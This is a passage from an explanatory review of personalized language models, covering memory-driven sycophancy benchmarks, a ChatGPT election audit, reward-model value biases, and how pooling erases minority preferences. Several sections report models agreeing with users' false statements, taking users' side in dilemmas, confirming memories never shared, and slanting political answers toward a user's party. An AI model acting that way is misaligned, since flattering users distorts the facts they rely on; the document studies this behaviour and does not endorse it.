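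Developers increasingly replace human judges with language models, which need written grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write such instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 pairs of instructions, one stressing a value and the other its opposite. By the end of training, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind and 36.9% with the second. They had picked the 20 values because they expected this result, and 20 random values gave differences in both directions. Still, grading instructions are a plausible way for a value judgment about good manners to affect what a model presents as true.

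### Facts and values under the same memory

The 6.97-point increase combines claims about facts, which a user component should leave alone, with claims about morals, which it may properly affect. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, score them separately. In fact-level sycophancy, a model accepts a false statement that the user has made or implied. In value-level sycophancy, it takes the user's side in a moral or social dilemma whatever the circumstances. (A third kind, memory-level sycophancy, means confirming a memory that the user never shared.)

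The test has 100 questions of each of the first two kinds, based on long dialogues involving 20 speakers. Hu and colleagues asked each model the questions without memory and then with each of four memory systems. The table shows how well the models resisted sycophancy, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better. The figures with memory are averages over the four systems.

| Model | Facts, no memory | Facts, with memory | Values, no memory | Values, with memory |
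|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 40.0 | 83.4 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 60.2 | 87.8 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.4 | 54.7 | 94.0 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 47.6 | 91.8 | 57.9 |

With memory, resistance fell about as much for facts as for values, and for Qwen3-8B it fell considerably more for facts. If these models had kept facts apart from what they knew about the user, the first pair of columns would be equal. Memory apparently made the models more accommodating in general. The questions were written to invite agreement, so the scores reflect how a model behaves under pressure more than its usual accuracy.

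Hu and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. Adjusted for length, the retrieved memories received more than twice as much attention as the question. The memory systems also supplied memories when none were relevant to the question. Filtering or compressing the memories before the model read them helped only partly, and often made the models worse at using relevant memories.

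### The election audit

These experiments used invented users, study chatbots or questions that invited agreement. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested ChatGPT through real users' accounts. In the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent a set of political questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The models were not told which answers had used memory.

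Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question and setting stay the same. Suppose two answers without memory differed by 0.8 points on average, and an answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.9. Only the extra 0.1 could be due to memory. The researchers found an effect of about this size, 0.12 standard deviations. Answers with memory also moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

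The questions were of four kinds, and they don't all test the same thing:

- Local election news, such as what happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron.
- The candidates' positions, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corporate corruption.
- The record of the current administration, such as how tariffs had affected the country.
- Voting advice, such as whom to support in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most.

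Memory changed the slant of answers most for questions related to news. A system that separated facts from values would do the opposite, since an account of a rally should be the same for everyone, while voting advice can properly depend on what the user cares about. However, the judges rated slant, not accuracy, and an answer can lean toward one party by choosing which true things to mention. The researchers found no substantial change in tone or sources and attribute the differences to emphasis. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to audit findings quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026).

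When users asked for voting advice, the judges found that ChatGPT explicitly recommended whom to support in only 2 of 576 answers, both with memory on. In one published example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer without memory, rated 0, and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with it, rated −3. In the other, a Republican in Ohio asked about drug costs, and the answer's rating moved from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it. Both users had already stated in the question what mattered most to them, so memory was adding something beyond those stated priorities.

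The effect seems smaller than in some earlier work. In 2023, Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation before asking factual questions about public figures and organizations. Left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about left-leaning figures and organizations. But a stated affiliation is a much stronger hint than whatever ChatGPT had picked up from ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show that models have improved. The audit may also understate total personalization, because a chatbot often still has access to the user's name and approximate location when memory is off.

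An average shift of a tenth of a point is too small for any one user to notice or to justify saying that ChatGPT gives Democrats and Republicans different facts, but it could add up over many questions and users. People may also not be looking for it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, all twenty participants in one interview study preferred AI tools to going directly to news publishers, partly because they believed the tools were less biased. The Princeton results are preliminary, and the researchers expect some of the numbers to change.

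### Values in the shared component

A model that favoured the same values for everybody would pass the invariance test, because its answers wouldn't depend on who was asking. So passing doesn't show that the shared component is neutral. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) check directly for this kind of bias in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model. If the preference data alone determined its values, two reward models trained on the same data should have the same values, whichever language model they started from.

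Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model 54 short questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the rankings using psychologists' lists of words about agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

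The same difference appeared in the language models before any training on preferences. To compare them, the researchers used a subtraction like the one in emulated fine-tuning, which treats the difference between two models' predictions as a reward. If a word has probability p in Gemma and q in Llama, its score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps irrelevant words from getting high scores. A word whose probability is 0.1 in Gemma and 0.4 in Llama gets a score of about 0.35. A stray symbol whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger ratio, but its score is only about 0.000003. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had nearly the lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

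The researchers also trained their own reward models from both starting points, using the same settings and data for each, and repeated this with different sources and amounts of preference data. The difference reappeared, and they call it "surprisingly durable".

The designs described earlier are vulnerable to this problem, including LoRe, which builds on an existing reward model. A user who supplies enough comparisons could outweigh an inherited preference for freedom over love if the shared features can represent that difference, but a new user with no data would get the inherited preference. Partial pooling has a similar problem, because the population mean could partly reflect the choice between Llama and Gemma rather than what the population prefers.

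The inheritance also blurs the line between knowledge and values, as the sceptics might have predicted. A pretrained model's probability for "Love" reflects how likely that word is to come next in a text, which is a kind of factual knowledge. Once a developer turns that model into a reward model, the same probability helps determine which answers score well, even though no one decided that a model built on Llama should score freedom above love.

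The practical effect may be modest. Naming the greatest thing ever in one word is very different from giving medical advice, and the two families' answers overlap considerably. On average, communion words made up 5 of the top 10 answers for Gemma-based models and 3.7 for Llama-based models, which had 2.3 agency words. The finding covers only two model families. Their developers could in principle measure and correct such a bias if they agreed on what a neutral ranking would be.

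### Impossible, or not yet achieved?

The evidence shows that common ways of personalizing language models don't keep facts separate from what the models know about the user, but the failures vary too much between models to show that separation is impossible. For example, Claude 4.6 Opus hardly reacted to a matched profile, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with students' real histories. Nearly all the models in these experiments are at least a generation old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The exception is the election audit, which found a small effect.

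The studies also tested only one way of building a user component. They all put the user's information in the prompt, where nothing marks it as relevant only to values. None trained a language model to give different users the same facts, and none tested a separate set of weights like that of Barreto and colleagues, which only ranks finished answers.

Low sensitivity to the user doesn't prove that a model separates facts from what it knows about the user. A model that ignored its users entirely would pass every test of whether its facts stay the same across users, but it would be useless as a personalized assistant. To demonstrate separation convincingly, a system would have to adapt to a user's values and keep its facts constant in the same answer.

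One could test this by building three assistants from the same pretrained model. The first would read a user's profile in the prompt, as current systems do. The second would read the same profile, but its training would penalize changes in its factual statements when the user's values changed but their circumstances did not. The third would establish the facts before seeing the profile's description of the user's values, then use that description to make a recommendation. The third design guarantees that this description can't affect the first step, but the second step could still distort or omit facts.

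Researchers would then compare the assistants on users and subjects that weren't in the assistants' training. They would need purely factual questions, questions that depend on values, and above all questions like C's that involve both. They should ask each question several times, as the Princeton team did. A simple paired comparison needs nearly 800 pairs of answers to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five.

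If the second assistant fitted users' values as well as the first did, and the facts it stated varied no more between users than between repetitions of the same prompt, then entanglement would be a product of current training methods. If every gain in factual consistency reduced the ability to personalize, even in larger models with more training, the sceptics' case would be much stronger, though still not proven, because someone might find a better method.

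Researchers couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the second assistant had separated the two kinds of information or had learned to disregard users whenever a question looked factual. To find out, they could record how patient B's profile changes the network's internal state, then add that change while the model is answering patient A. If the network kept values separate from facts, the recommendation would switch from the treatment to the drug and the stated success rate would stay at 0.7. If the rate also changed, the researchers could repeat the experiment layer by layer to find where facts and values become mixed.

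## Does a user component predict people better than one shared model?

Even a user component that did not alter shared world knowledge would be useless if one shared model predicted people's choices just as well. How much the component can improve predictions depends on how much people disagree with one another and how consistent each person's choices are.

### The room for personalization

A simple case of the two limits that Barreto and colleagues derived, for systems that can and can't distinguish between users, shows how these quantities combine. Suppose a share q of users, at least half, prefers the first of two answers, and each user picks their preferred answer with probability z. The limit is q × z + (1 − q) × (1 − z) for a shared model and z for a personalized one, so the most that personalization could add is

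gain = (1 − q) × (2z − 1)

The first factor measures disagreement and the second measures consistency. If 20% of users are in the minority and everyone picks their preferred answer nine times in ten, the gain is 16 percentage points, from 74% to 90%. The gain falls to 4 points if only 5% are in the minority, or if the minority stays at 20% but people pick their preferred answer only six times in ten.

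Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call the gap between these two limits the "room for personalization". They measured disagreement in three datasets.

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | Comparisons where at least 30% oppose the majority | How often the majority's choice matches a given user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
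| Reddit summaries | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

P-SOUPS uses artificial users with opposite preferences for expertise, informativeness and style, and PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as its users. Both kinds of user are perfectly consistent by design, so the only limit on personalization is how well a method can learn their preferences.

The Reddit annotators are real people, and their consistency is unknown. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9. If no model could predict these annotators more than 90% of the time, personalization could improve accuracy by only about 3 to 9 percentage points over always predicting the majority's verdict. The possible gain may be slightly larger, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority.

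### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, most of them built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The best on all three datasets was a personalized reward model that learns a code for each user. Its training minimizes a blend of two penalties:

α × (error with the user's own code) + (1 − α) × (error with a generic code)

The second term makes the model learn what users have in common, so data from one user can improve predictions for another.

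Training a separate reward model for each person came second, and sharing data improved on it by at most 6%. The small gain is not very surprising, because each user had supplied thousands of comparisons. With that much individual data, partial pooling gives the population little weight, so separate models should do nearly as well.

Personalization generally helped more on datasets with more room for it. The gains were largest on P-SOUPS, where the methods differed by up to 36%. On the Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods, including the shared model, performed about equally well. The exception was showing the language model three of the user's past choices in the prompt, which did little better than guessing on any dataset.

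The ranking changed for new PersonalLLM users who had supplied only 30 to 300 comparisons. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a small network to predict a person's preferences from a few examples, performed best. Its accuracy was close to that of separate models trained on far more data, although it had failed to learn the users' conflicting preferences in P-SOUPS. Giving a new user the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the shared model.

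Personalization also sometimes made a reward model worse at general judgments. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already good at judging reasoning and safety, and trained it further on one user's choices at a time. Its scores on a general test of those abilities fell by up to 20% with P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM users, but hardly changed with the Reddit annotators.

This is to be expected if the same parameters hold both knowledge and values, because fitting a user's tastes can then damage the model's ability to recognize a sound argument. Freezing the shared features and fitting only a few weights would protect the features themselves, but this experiment didn't test such a design. A lower safety score is also ambiguous, because some users may prefer answers that the test counts as unsafe.

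### When the shared model wins

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested several methods for new users in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* and got less encouraging results. The table shows the percentage of choices each reward model predicted correctly. PReF is another method that gives each user weights on shared features.

| Method | Reddit summaries | PRISM, one comparison per user | PRISM, all comparisons | Paper titles |
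|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for all | 73.7 | 77.9 | 64.5 | 85.0 |
| PAL | 87.0 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| LoRe | 82.6 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 65.6 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 74.3 | 62.7 | 51.5 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 68.4 | 60.3 | 43.6 |

PAL and LoRe clearly beat the shared model on the Reddit data. This is compatible with Dong and colleagues' findings, because Rezk and colleagues used a version of the data in which users have simple, two-way preferences about style, which gives personalization more opportunity to help.

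On PRISM, the shared model beat every personalized method. Rezk and colleagues emphasize the larger gap in the second column, but those figures come from a single comparison for each of 139 new users, too few to distinguish methods that score within a few points of each other. With all the comparisons, the shared model led PReF by only 1.8 points. A second shared model, which averages the reward over all the words in an answer, scored 59.2%, below most of the personalized methods. How developers build the shared model can therefore matter more than whether they personalize it.

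LoRe's developers had reported that it beat a single reward model by 10 points on PRISM, but in this test it trailed by 8. The two tests started from different models, which may explain part of the reversal. Rezk and colleagues also blame released code that doesn't reproduce published results, and earlier papers that left out unpersonalized baselines or used datasets that can't be compared.

The paper titles come from Pref-LaMP, a benchmark that Rezk and colleagues built. Each comparison pairs a researcher's own title for a paper with the title of a different paper on a similar subject. A shared model can probably reject many of the wrong titles without knowing the researcher's taste, because they don't fit the abstract. Personalization may therefore improve predictions only slightly on these comparisons.

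### Predicting choices and writing better answers

The purpose of a reward model is to improve what users read. Rezk and colleagues used the reward models to guide a language model as it wrote. At each step, the system considers several possible next words and picks the one with the highest total of

log(probability of the word) + λ × (reward for the word)

where λ sets how much the reward counts. They then checked whether this combined score ranked the answers that users preferred above the ones they rejected. Methods with more accurate reward models did only slightly better. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.08 and 0.31 on the Reddit data. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.31 means that two methods come in the same order on both measures about 66% of the time, and 0.08 means 54%, where chance would give 50%.

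Pref-LaMP allows a more direct test because it contains titles that the researchers wrote themselves. Rezk and colleagues had language models write titles and measured how many words these shared with the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Titles from a 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.5 without guidance and 46.0 with guidance from either the shared reward model or LoRe, although the shared model had predicted choices about 19 points more accurately than LoRe.

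The shared reward model scored the titles it had guided higher than the unguided ones in 99.9% of cases, but the real gain was half a point. A reward model's scores were therefore no help in judging output it had guided. Some earlier evaluations had relied on this kind of circular test.

Putting eight of the researcher's past examples in the prompt worked best, raising the score to 47.4, or to 48.9 if the system chose the most relevant ones. With the smallest language model, which had half a billion parameters, examples made the titles worse. Examples beat every reward model only when the language model had at least 3 billion parameters.

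Rezk and colleagues therefore advise developers to use examples in the prompt instead of personalized reward models. The evidence is fairly narrow, since a good title can share few words with the author's own, and past titles on related subjects may supply useful words as well as a personal style. The advice also has a drawback for anyone who wants to separate knowledge from values, because including the user's history in the prompt led models to change their factual answers in the experiments of the previous section.

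### Personalized RewardBench

A higher score on a personalized test doesn't necessarily come from personalization. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet these wishes and one to avoid them, and a reward model has to pick the answer that meets them.

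The best scores were 72.4% for questions about art and entertainment, 75.9% for lifestyle and 75.5% for society and culture. All three belonged to Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, and it achieved them without seeing any information about the users. Models trained with personalized methods scored between about 49% and 68%, although the comparison is hard on them because the benchmark has only one question per user. (Newer general models may well do better than Gemini 3 Flash.)

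A model can score well above 50% without information about the user because the two answers also differ in general quality, and what one person wants from an answer overlaps with what most people want. Human raters gave the preferred answers an average of about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4.

Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Giving them a list of what the user would want this time, which a separate model was trained to infer from those questions, usually restored the lost accuracy and often raised accuracy above its original level. A user component may therefore be more useful if it states what the user wants than if it stores raw history. A written list is also easier for the user to correct.

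Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts the quality of the resulting answers better than earlier benchmarks do. But the correlation between its ranking of reward models and their ranking by answer quality was only 0.26 when the models selected among finished answers and 0.37 when developers used them for training. With six reward models, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

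### Being less sure about the user

Methods that fit a few choices too confidently can do worse than the average. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* addresses this by estimating how uncertain each user's profile is. Its method, VRF, combines evidence from the user's choices and counts more precise evidence more heavily, much as partial pooling does, so the uncertainty falls as choices accumulate. VRF then derives the user's weights by comparing the user's profile with a small set of shared profiles.

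VRF is also more cautious when the shared reward features disagree about an answer. If m is the first answer's average lead under the user's weights, and v is the variance of that lead across features, the predicted probability that the user prefers the first answer is

σ(m / √(1 + πv / 8))

Suppose a user weights two features equally. One favours the first answer by 3, and the other favours the second by 1. The first answer leads by 1 on average, which would ordinarily give a 73% probability that the user prefers it. VRF lowers this to 65% because the variance is 4.

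On PRISM, VRF predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for a single shared model. The reliability of its probabilities improved more. They typically differed from how often it was right by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. A system could use these probabilities to decide when a prediction is uncertain enough to ask someone what they want.

With the most diverse PersonalLLM users, VRF scored 95.3% and the shared model 90.4%. These simulated users are perfectly consistent, so a score of 100% is possible, and VRF closed about half the gap between the shared model and that score. Four older methods, including LoRe and PAL, scored between 86.6% and 89.0%, worse than the shared model, which has no personalization.

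The shared features can also be the weak point. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that combine several small "experts", with weights that depend on the prompt. Ordinary training produced experts that behaved almost identically, so reweighting them had little effect. Wang and colleagues changed the training so that each prompt relied on few experts and the experts' judgments differed. When they adapted the weights to new preferences with 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same design with ordinary training. In a separate test of general accuracy, the change lowered scores by 2 to 3 points.

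### Do users differ in the ways that matter?

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) looks for a theoretical reason why personalization works only sometimes. Each user's reward is again a weighted sum of shared features. In every round, a random user asks a question, the system samples answers, favoring those it currently scores highly, and the user chooses among them. The system then refits the features and everyone's weights to all the choices so far. This learner is simple because it never tries an answer just to gain information.

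The regret in a round is the difference between how much the user likes the best available answer and how much they like the one the system ranks first. Bounded total regret never exceeds some fixed amount, however long the system runs. If total regret grows logarithmically, each doubling of the number of rounds adds about the same amount, so mistakes become rarer but total regret keeps growing without limit.

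Suppose the system's features differ from the true ones by g(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. For user i, with weights w_i, this changes the reward by w_i · g(x, y). Kang measures how visible the error is to the population by the average of its square:

visibility = E[(w_i · g(x, y))²]

The diversity condition requires this average to stay above some positive number for every error that would change a recommendation, even when the system has almost the right weights. In other words, the users' weights must together cover every direction that could change which answer is best. Kang proves that total regret stays bounded if the condition holds. If it fails, regret grows at least logarithmically in the worst case for every learner that never moves too far from the original model when sampling answers.

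The condition certainly holds if the users' weights span all the features, which takes at least as many users as features. Suppose instead that there are two features, detail and plain language, and every user gives detail twice the weight of plain language. With weights of 2 and 1, an answer that scores 3 for detail and 0 for plain language is worth 6. If the system wrongly scored it 1 for detail and 4 for plain language, it would still be worth 6. The two totals would also match for any other weights in the same ratio, so no amount of data from these users could reveal the error.

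For a new user who weights the two features equally, the second answer is better, by 4 to 3, but the system would value the first at 5 and recommend it. If the training data had included people who weight the features equally, their choices would have exposed the mistake.

But the original users lose nothing, because the error doesn't change their rankings. They also all agree about every pair of answers, so a shared model could serve them equally well. Users with the same ratio fail the simple test of spanning all the features, but that alone doesn't make regret grow.

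The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- There is a fixed, finite set of users with stable weights, and their choices follow the logit model.
- The true features and weights are among those the system can represent, and it always finds the best fit to the data.
- The possible features and weights form a closed and bounded set, and rewards vary continuously.
- For every user and question, one answer is best by at least some fixed margin.

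The last assumption is hard to meet in language, where many answers are nearly equally good. Together, the last two assumptions seem to guarantee the diversity condition. If an error became invisible to every user while the weights became exact, everyone's rewards would be the same as under the true features, so no recommendation could be wrong. If the assumptions do guarantee diversity, the logarithmic result would never apply. Kang's own result for a fixed dataset also suggests this, since it shows that the chance of a serious error falls exponentially as data accumulate, without assuming diversity.

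Diversity is therefore more useful for thinking about new users, whom the theorem doesn't cover, than for separating bounded from growing regret. It could help explain the mixed results, because methods like LoRe and PAL learn features from one group and apply them to another. Kang didn't measure diversity in PRISM or the other real datasets, so this explanation is untested.

Kang's simulations used only diverse populations. In one, ten users with ten features each had 100 questions and 100 possible answers, and total regret levelled off as predicted. But even in the fastest run to settle, the last mistake came in round 102,781, after roughly 10,000 choices from each user. These users had to teach the system the features as well as their own weights, while a new user of an established system would only have to teach it their weights. Still, bounded regret doesn't mean fast learning, and the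 new PRISM users in the tests by Rezk and colleagues had supplied only about 14 comparisons each.

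## Does borrowing from the population erase minority preferences?

A system with so few comparisons from a new user has to rely on what it has learned from other people. This helps users who resemble those people, but a user whose preferences differ from most people's in the data could get a user component that mostly records the majority's preferences.

Borrowing from the population can erase minority preferences in three ways. Developers may fit one reward to everyone, shrinkage may pull a user's weights too far toward the average, or the shared features may leave out something that only a few people care about. More data from the user will eventually correct excessive shrinkage, but it can't fix a reward that ignores who is choosing or supply a missing feature.

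### One reward for everyone

Whenever one group outnumbers another, complete pooling fits the smaller group worse, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove. Suppose a share m of users belongs to the majority and prefers the first of two answers with probability p, while the minority prefers it with probability q. A single reward model fitted to enough of their choices gives the first answer a probability of

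m × p + (1 − m) × q

The fitted probability differs from the minority's own probability by m × |p − q|, and from the majority's by only (1 − m) × |p − q|. If the majority's probability p is 0.9, the minority's probability q is 0.2, and the majority's share of users m is 60%, the fitted probability is 0.62, which is off by 0.42 for the minority. If the majority grows to 90% of users, the minority's error rises to 0.63, while the majority's falls from 0.28 to 0.07.

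*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how group size affects the accuracy of a single reward model, using two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%. When it was ten times as large, accuracy for the second was 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

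Li and colleagues describe the standard method as majority voting. That is accurate when there are only two answers and the system shows the one with the higher reward. With more than two answers, the method follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often it beats the others on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for a reward model that can assign any scores and has unlimited comparisons in which every pair of answers is equally common.

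If an answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, differed from its actual average, adjusting its score would improve the fit. The two averages are therefore equal at the best fit. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so it also has a higher actual win rate.

Suppose 60% of users rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and all of those with Z, for an average of 70%. The reward model scores Y highest, although most people prefer X. Without Z in the data, X would come first, so whether the minority's favorite wins can depend on an answer that no user will ever see.

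In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the result to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also point out that this dependence on the choice of alternatives remains even with unlimited data.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If everyone in the majority claimed to like Y least, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win.

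A comparison records which answer somebody prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. Suppose the information costs 80% of students 0.5 each and is worth 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 1.6, but leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons. (Family income is a circumstance, not a value, so this assistant could simply ask about it.)

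If the grant information were worth only 0.1 to the low-income students, its average value would be −0.38, but everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover average utilities from anonymous comparisons. The standard method does rank answers by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer, such as the same bell curve. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences gives more influence to people with extreme views.

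### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same bias in terms of whose preferences count. If rewards are weighted sums of features, and the differences between answers follow a bell curve, standard training recovers an average of people's preferences, weighted by how unpredictable each person's choices are. As a result, people with the strongest preferences get the least weight. In one example, an option is worth 1 to 70% of users and −M to everyone else, and the standard method favours it however large M becomes.

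The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, keeps the anonymous data but changes the penalty. Standard training penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was. The sign estimator counts only whether each prediction was right, so training maximizes the number of pairs on which the model agrees with the majority. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. The answer with the higher average utility then always wins a majority, and two answers with equal averages split the vote evenly.

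Aouad and colleagues tested the method on about 44,000 pairs of answers and 200 simulated people based on real people's survey responses. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63 to 41 degrees. Disagreement with the ranking by average utility fell from about 12% to 8%, even though the simulated preferences weren't symmetric.

This is a better estimate of the average, but it does little for minority users. In the example with 70% of users on one side, preferences aren't symmetric, and the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the standard method. Even a perfect estimate of the average would be wrong for someone who wants the opposite of what most people want.

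Comparisons can also make a conflict look worse than it is. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether answers were acceptable, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking one winner would discard another that most of its judges accepted. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, for Malaya, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and independent judgments at that rate would give about the same 79%, so the figure isn't evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. But it suggests that a majority can often tolerate an answer that a minority prefers.

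### Shrinkage toward the majority

A system that fits each user's weights separately can still give a minority user the wrong weights. Suppose 90% of users like detailed answers and have a weight of +1 on detail, while the other 10% dislike them and have a weight of −1. The population mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.36. Each observation of a user has a noise variance of 4.

A minority user supplies four observations that average −1, exactly their true weight. The shrinkage weight is 0.36 / (0.36 + 4/4), or about 0.26, so the estimate is

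0.8 + 0.26 × (−1 − 0.8) ≈ +0.32

The system estimates that this person likes detail. If the average stays at −1, the estimate doesn't become negative until the ninth observation. For a majority user, the estimate has the right sign before they supply any data.

Partial pooling makes a minority user's estimate less noisy, as its defenders argue, but it also adds bias. After four observations, noise contributes 1 to the expected squared error of a separate estimate and only 0.07 to that of a partially pooled one. Bias adds another 1.75 to the partially pooled estimate's error, for a total of 1.82. This user is better off with partial pooling after one observation, when the expected error is 2.75 with it and 4 without it, but worse off from the second observation onward.

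The defence works better for people who are less unusual. With population variance t, noise variance s and n observations, shrinkage reduces a person's expected squared error whenever their true value is within

√(2t + s/n)

of the population mean. Anyone within 1.4 standard deviations of the mean therefore benefits, however much data they supply. The minority user in the example is 3 standard deviations away.

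People who are unusual in one respect are often ordinary in others. Suppose there were ten features like detail, with four observations of each, and a user was in the minority on only one. Their total expected squared error would be about 2.6 with shrinkage and 10 without it. This improvement may not satisfy someone who cares most about their one unusual preference.

Shrinkage also fades as data accumulate. With the average still at −1, the estimate is −0.58 after 36 observations and −0.82 after 100. But this only works if the observations show how much detail the user wants. A system that predicts a user likes detail may show mostly detailed answers, and choices between two of those reveal little about whether the user would prefer a short one.

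### Features that only a few people need

More data can't help if the user's preference depends on something the shared features leave out. In designs such as those in LoRe and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, changing a user's weights only changes how much each existing feature counts.

Suppose a recipe assistant has 100 users. Half have a weight of +1 on detail and half have −1. Their weights on humour are split the same way, independently of detail. One user from each of the four combinations also has a weight of 2 on animal welfare, and the other 96 users are indifferent to it.

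If the developer allows only two features, the model that minimizes squared error keeps the two that account for most of the variation in people's weights. The squared weights add up to 100 for detail, 100 for humour and 16 for animal welfare, so the model drops animal welfare and still captures 93% of the total.

For the four users, animal welfare mattered twice as much as anything else. If two recipes differ only by one point on that feature, each of the four would choose the kinder recipe 88% of the time under the logit choice model. The two-feature model predicts 50%, and would still predict 50% after a thousand comparisons. At the same weight, more than 25 users would have to care about animal welfare before it displaced one of the other features. (A reward model trained on choices uses a different penalty from squared error, but it faces the same kind of trade-off.)

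A third feature would solve the problem here, but real users have many uncommon concerns. If 50 concerns each mattered to a different 2% of users, a model that left them all out would fail every user on one concern, though its average accuracy might look good. The system also has no reason to learn a feature that nobody in the training data cares about, which is the danger Kang's diversity condition describes.

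Recommender systems have a similar problem. Many fill in a table of users' ratings by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows that when a small group likes different things from everyone else and some ratings are missing, the simplest way to complete the table can be to set every estimated rating of the group's favourite items to zero. One remedy it studies is for majority users to deliberately interact with those items, which links the two sets of tastes in the data. A chatbot's developers could get a similar benefit by recruiting more raters with uncommon concerns, if they knew which concerns to look for.

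### What comparisons of methods found

Few comparisons of personalization methods report results for minority users separately. Dong and colleagues count someone as a minority user if the majority's choice matches theirs less than half the time. By that standard, only one of their three datasets had any minority users. The P-SOUPS dataset had none because its users, though they disagreed about everything, were split so evenly that no one was in the minority more than half the time.

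One of the eight simulated users in PersonalLLM made choices that matched the majority's only 33% of the time. A single reward model shared by all users failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate model trained only on this user's choices succeeded. The personalized model with the best average accuracy, which learned partly from other users, captured them only partly.

Dong and colleagues also judge that Group Preference Optimization doesn't protect minority viewpoints, although it adapted best to new users with little data. Both findings make sense, because a method that predicts a new user's preferences from many other people's will do well on average but badly for someone unlike those people. The evidence is weak because it comes from only one minority user, who was simulated.

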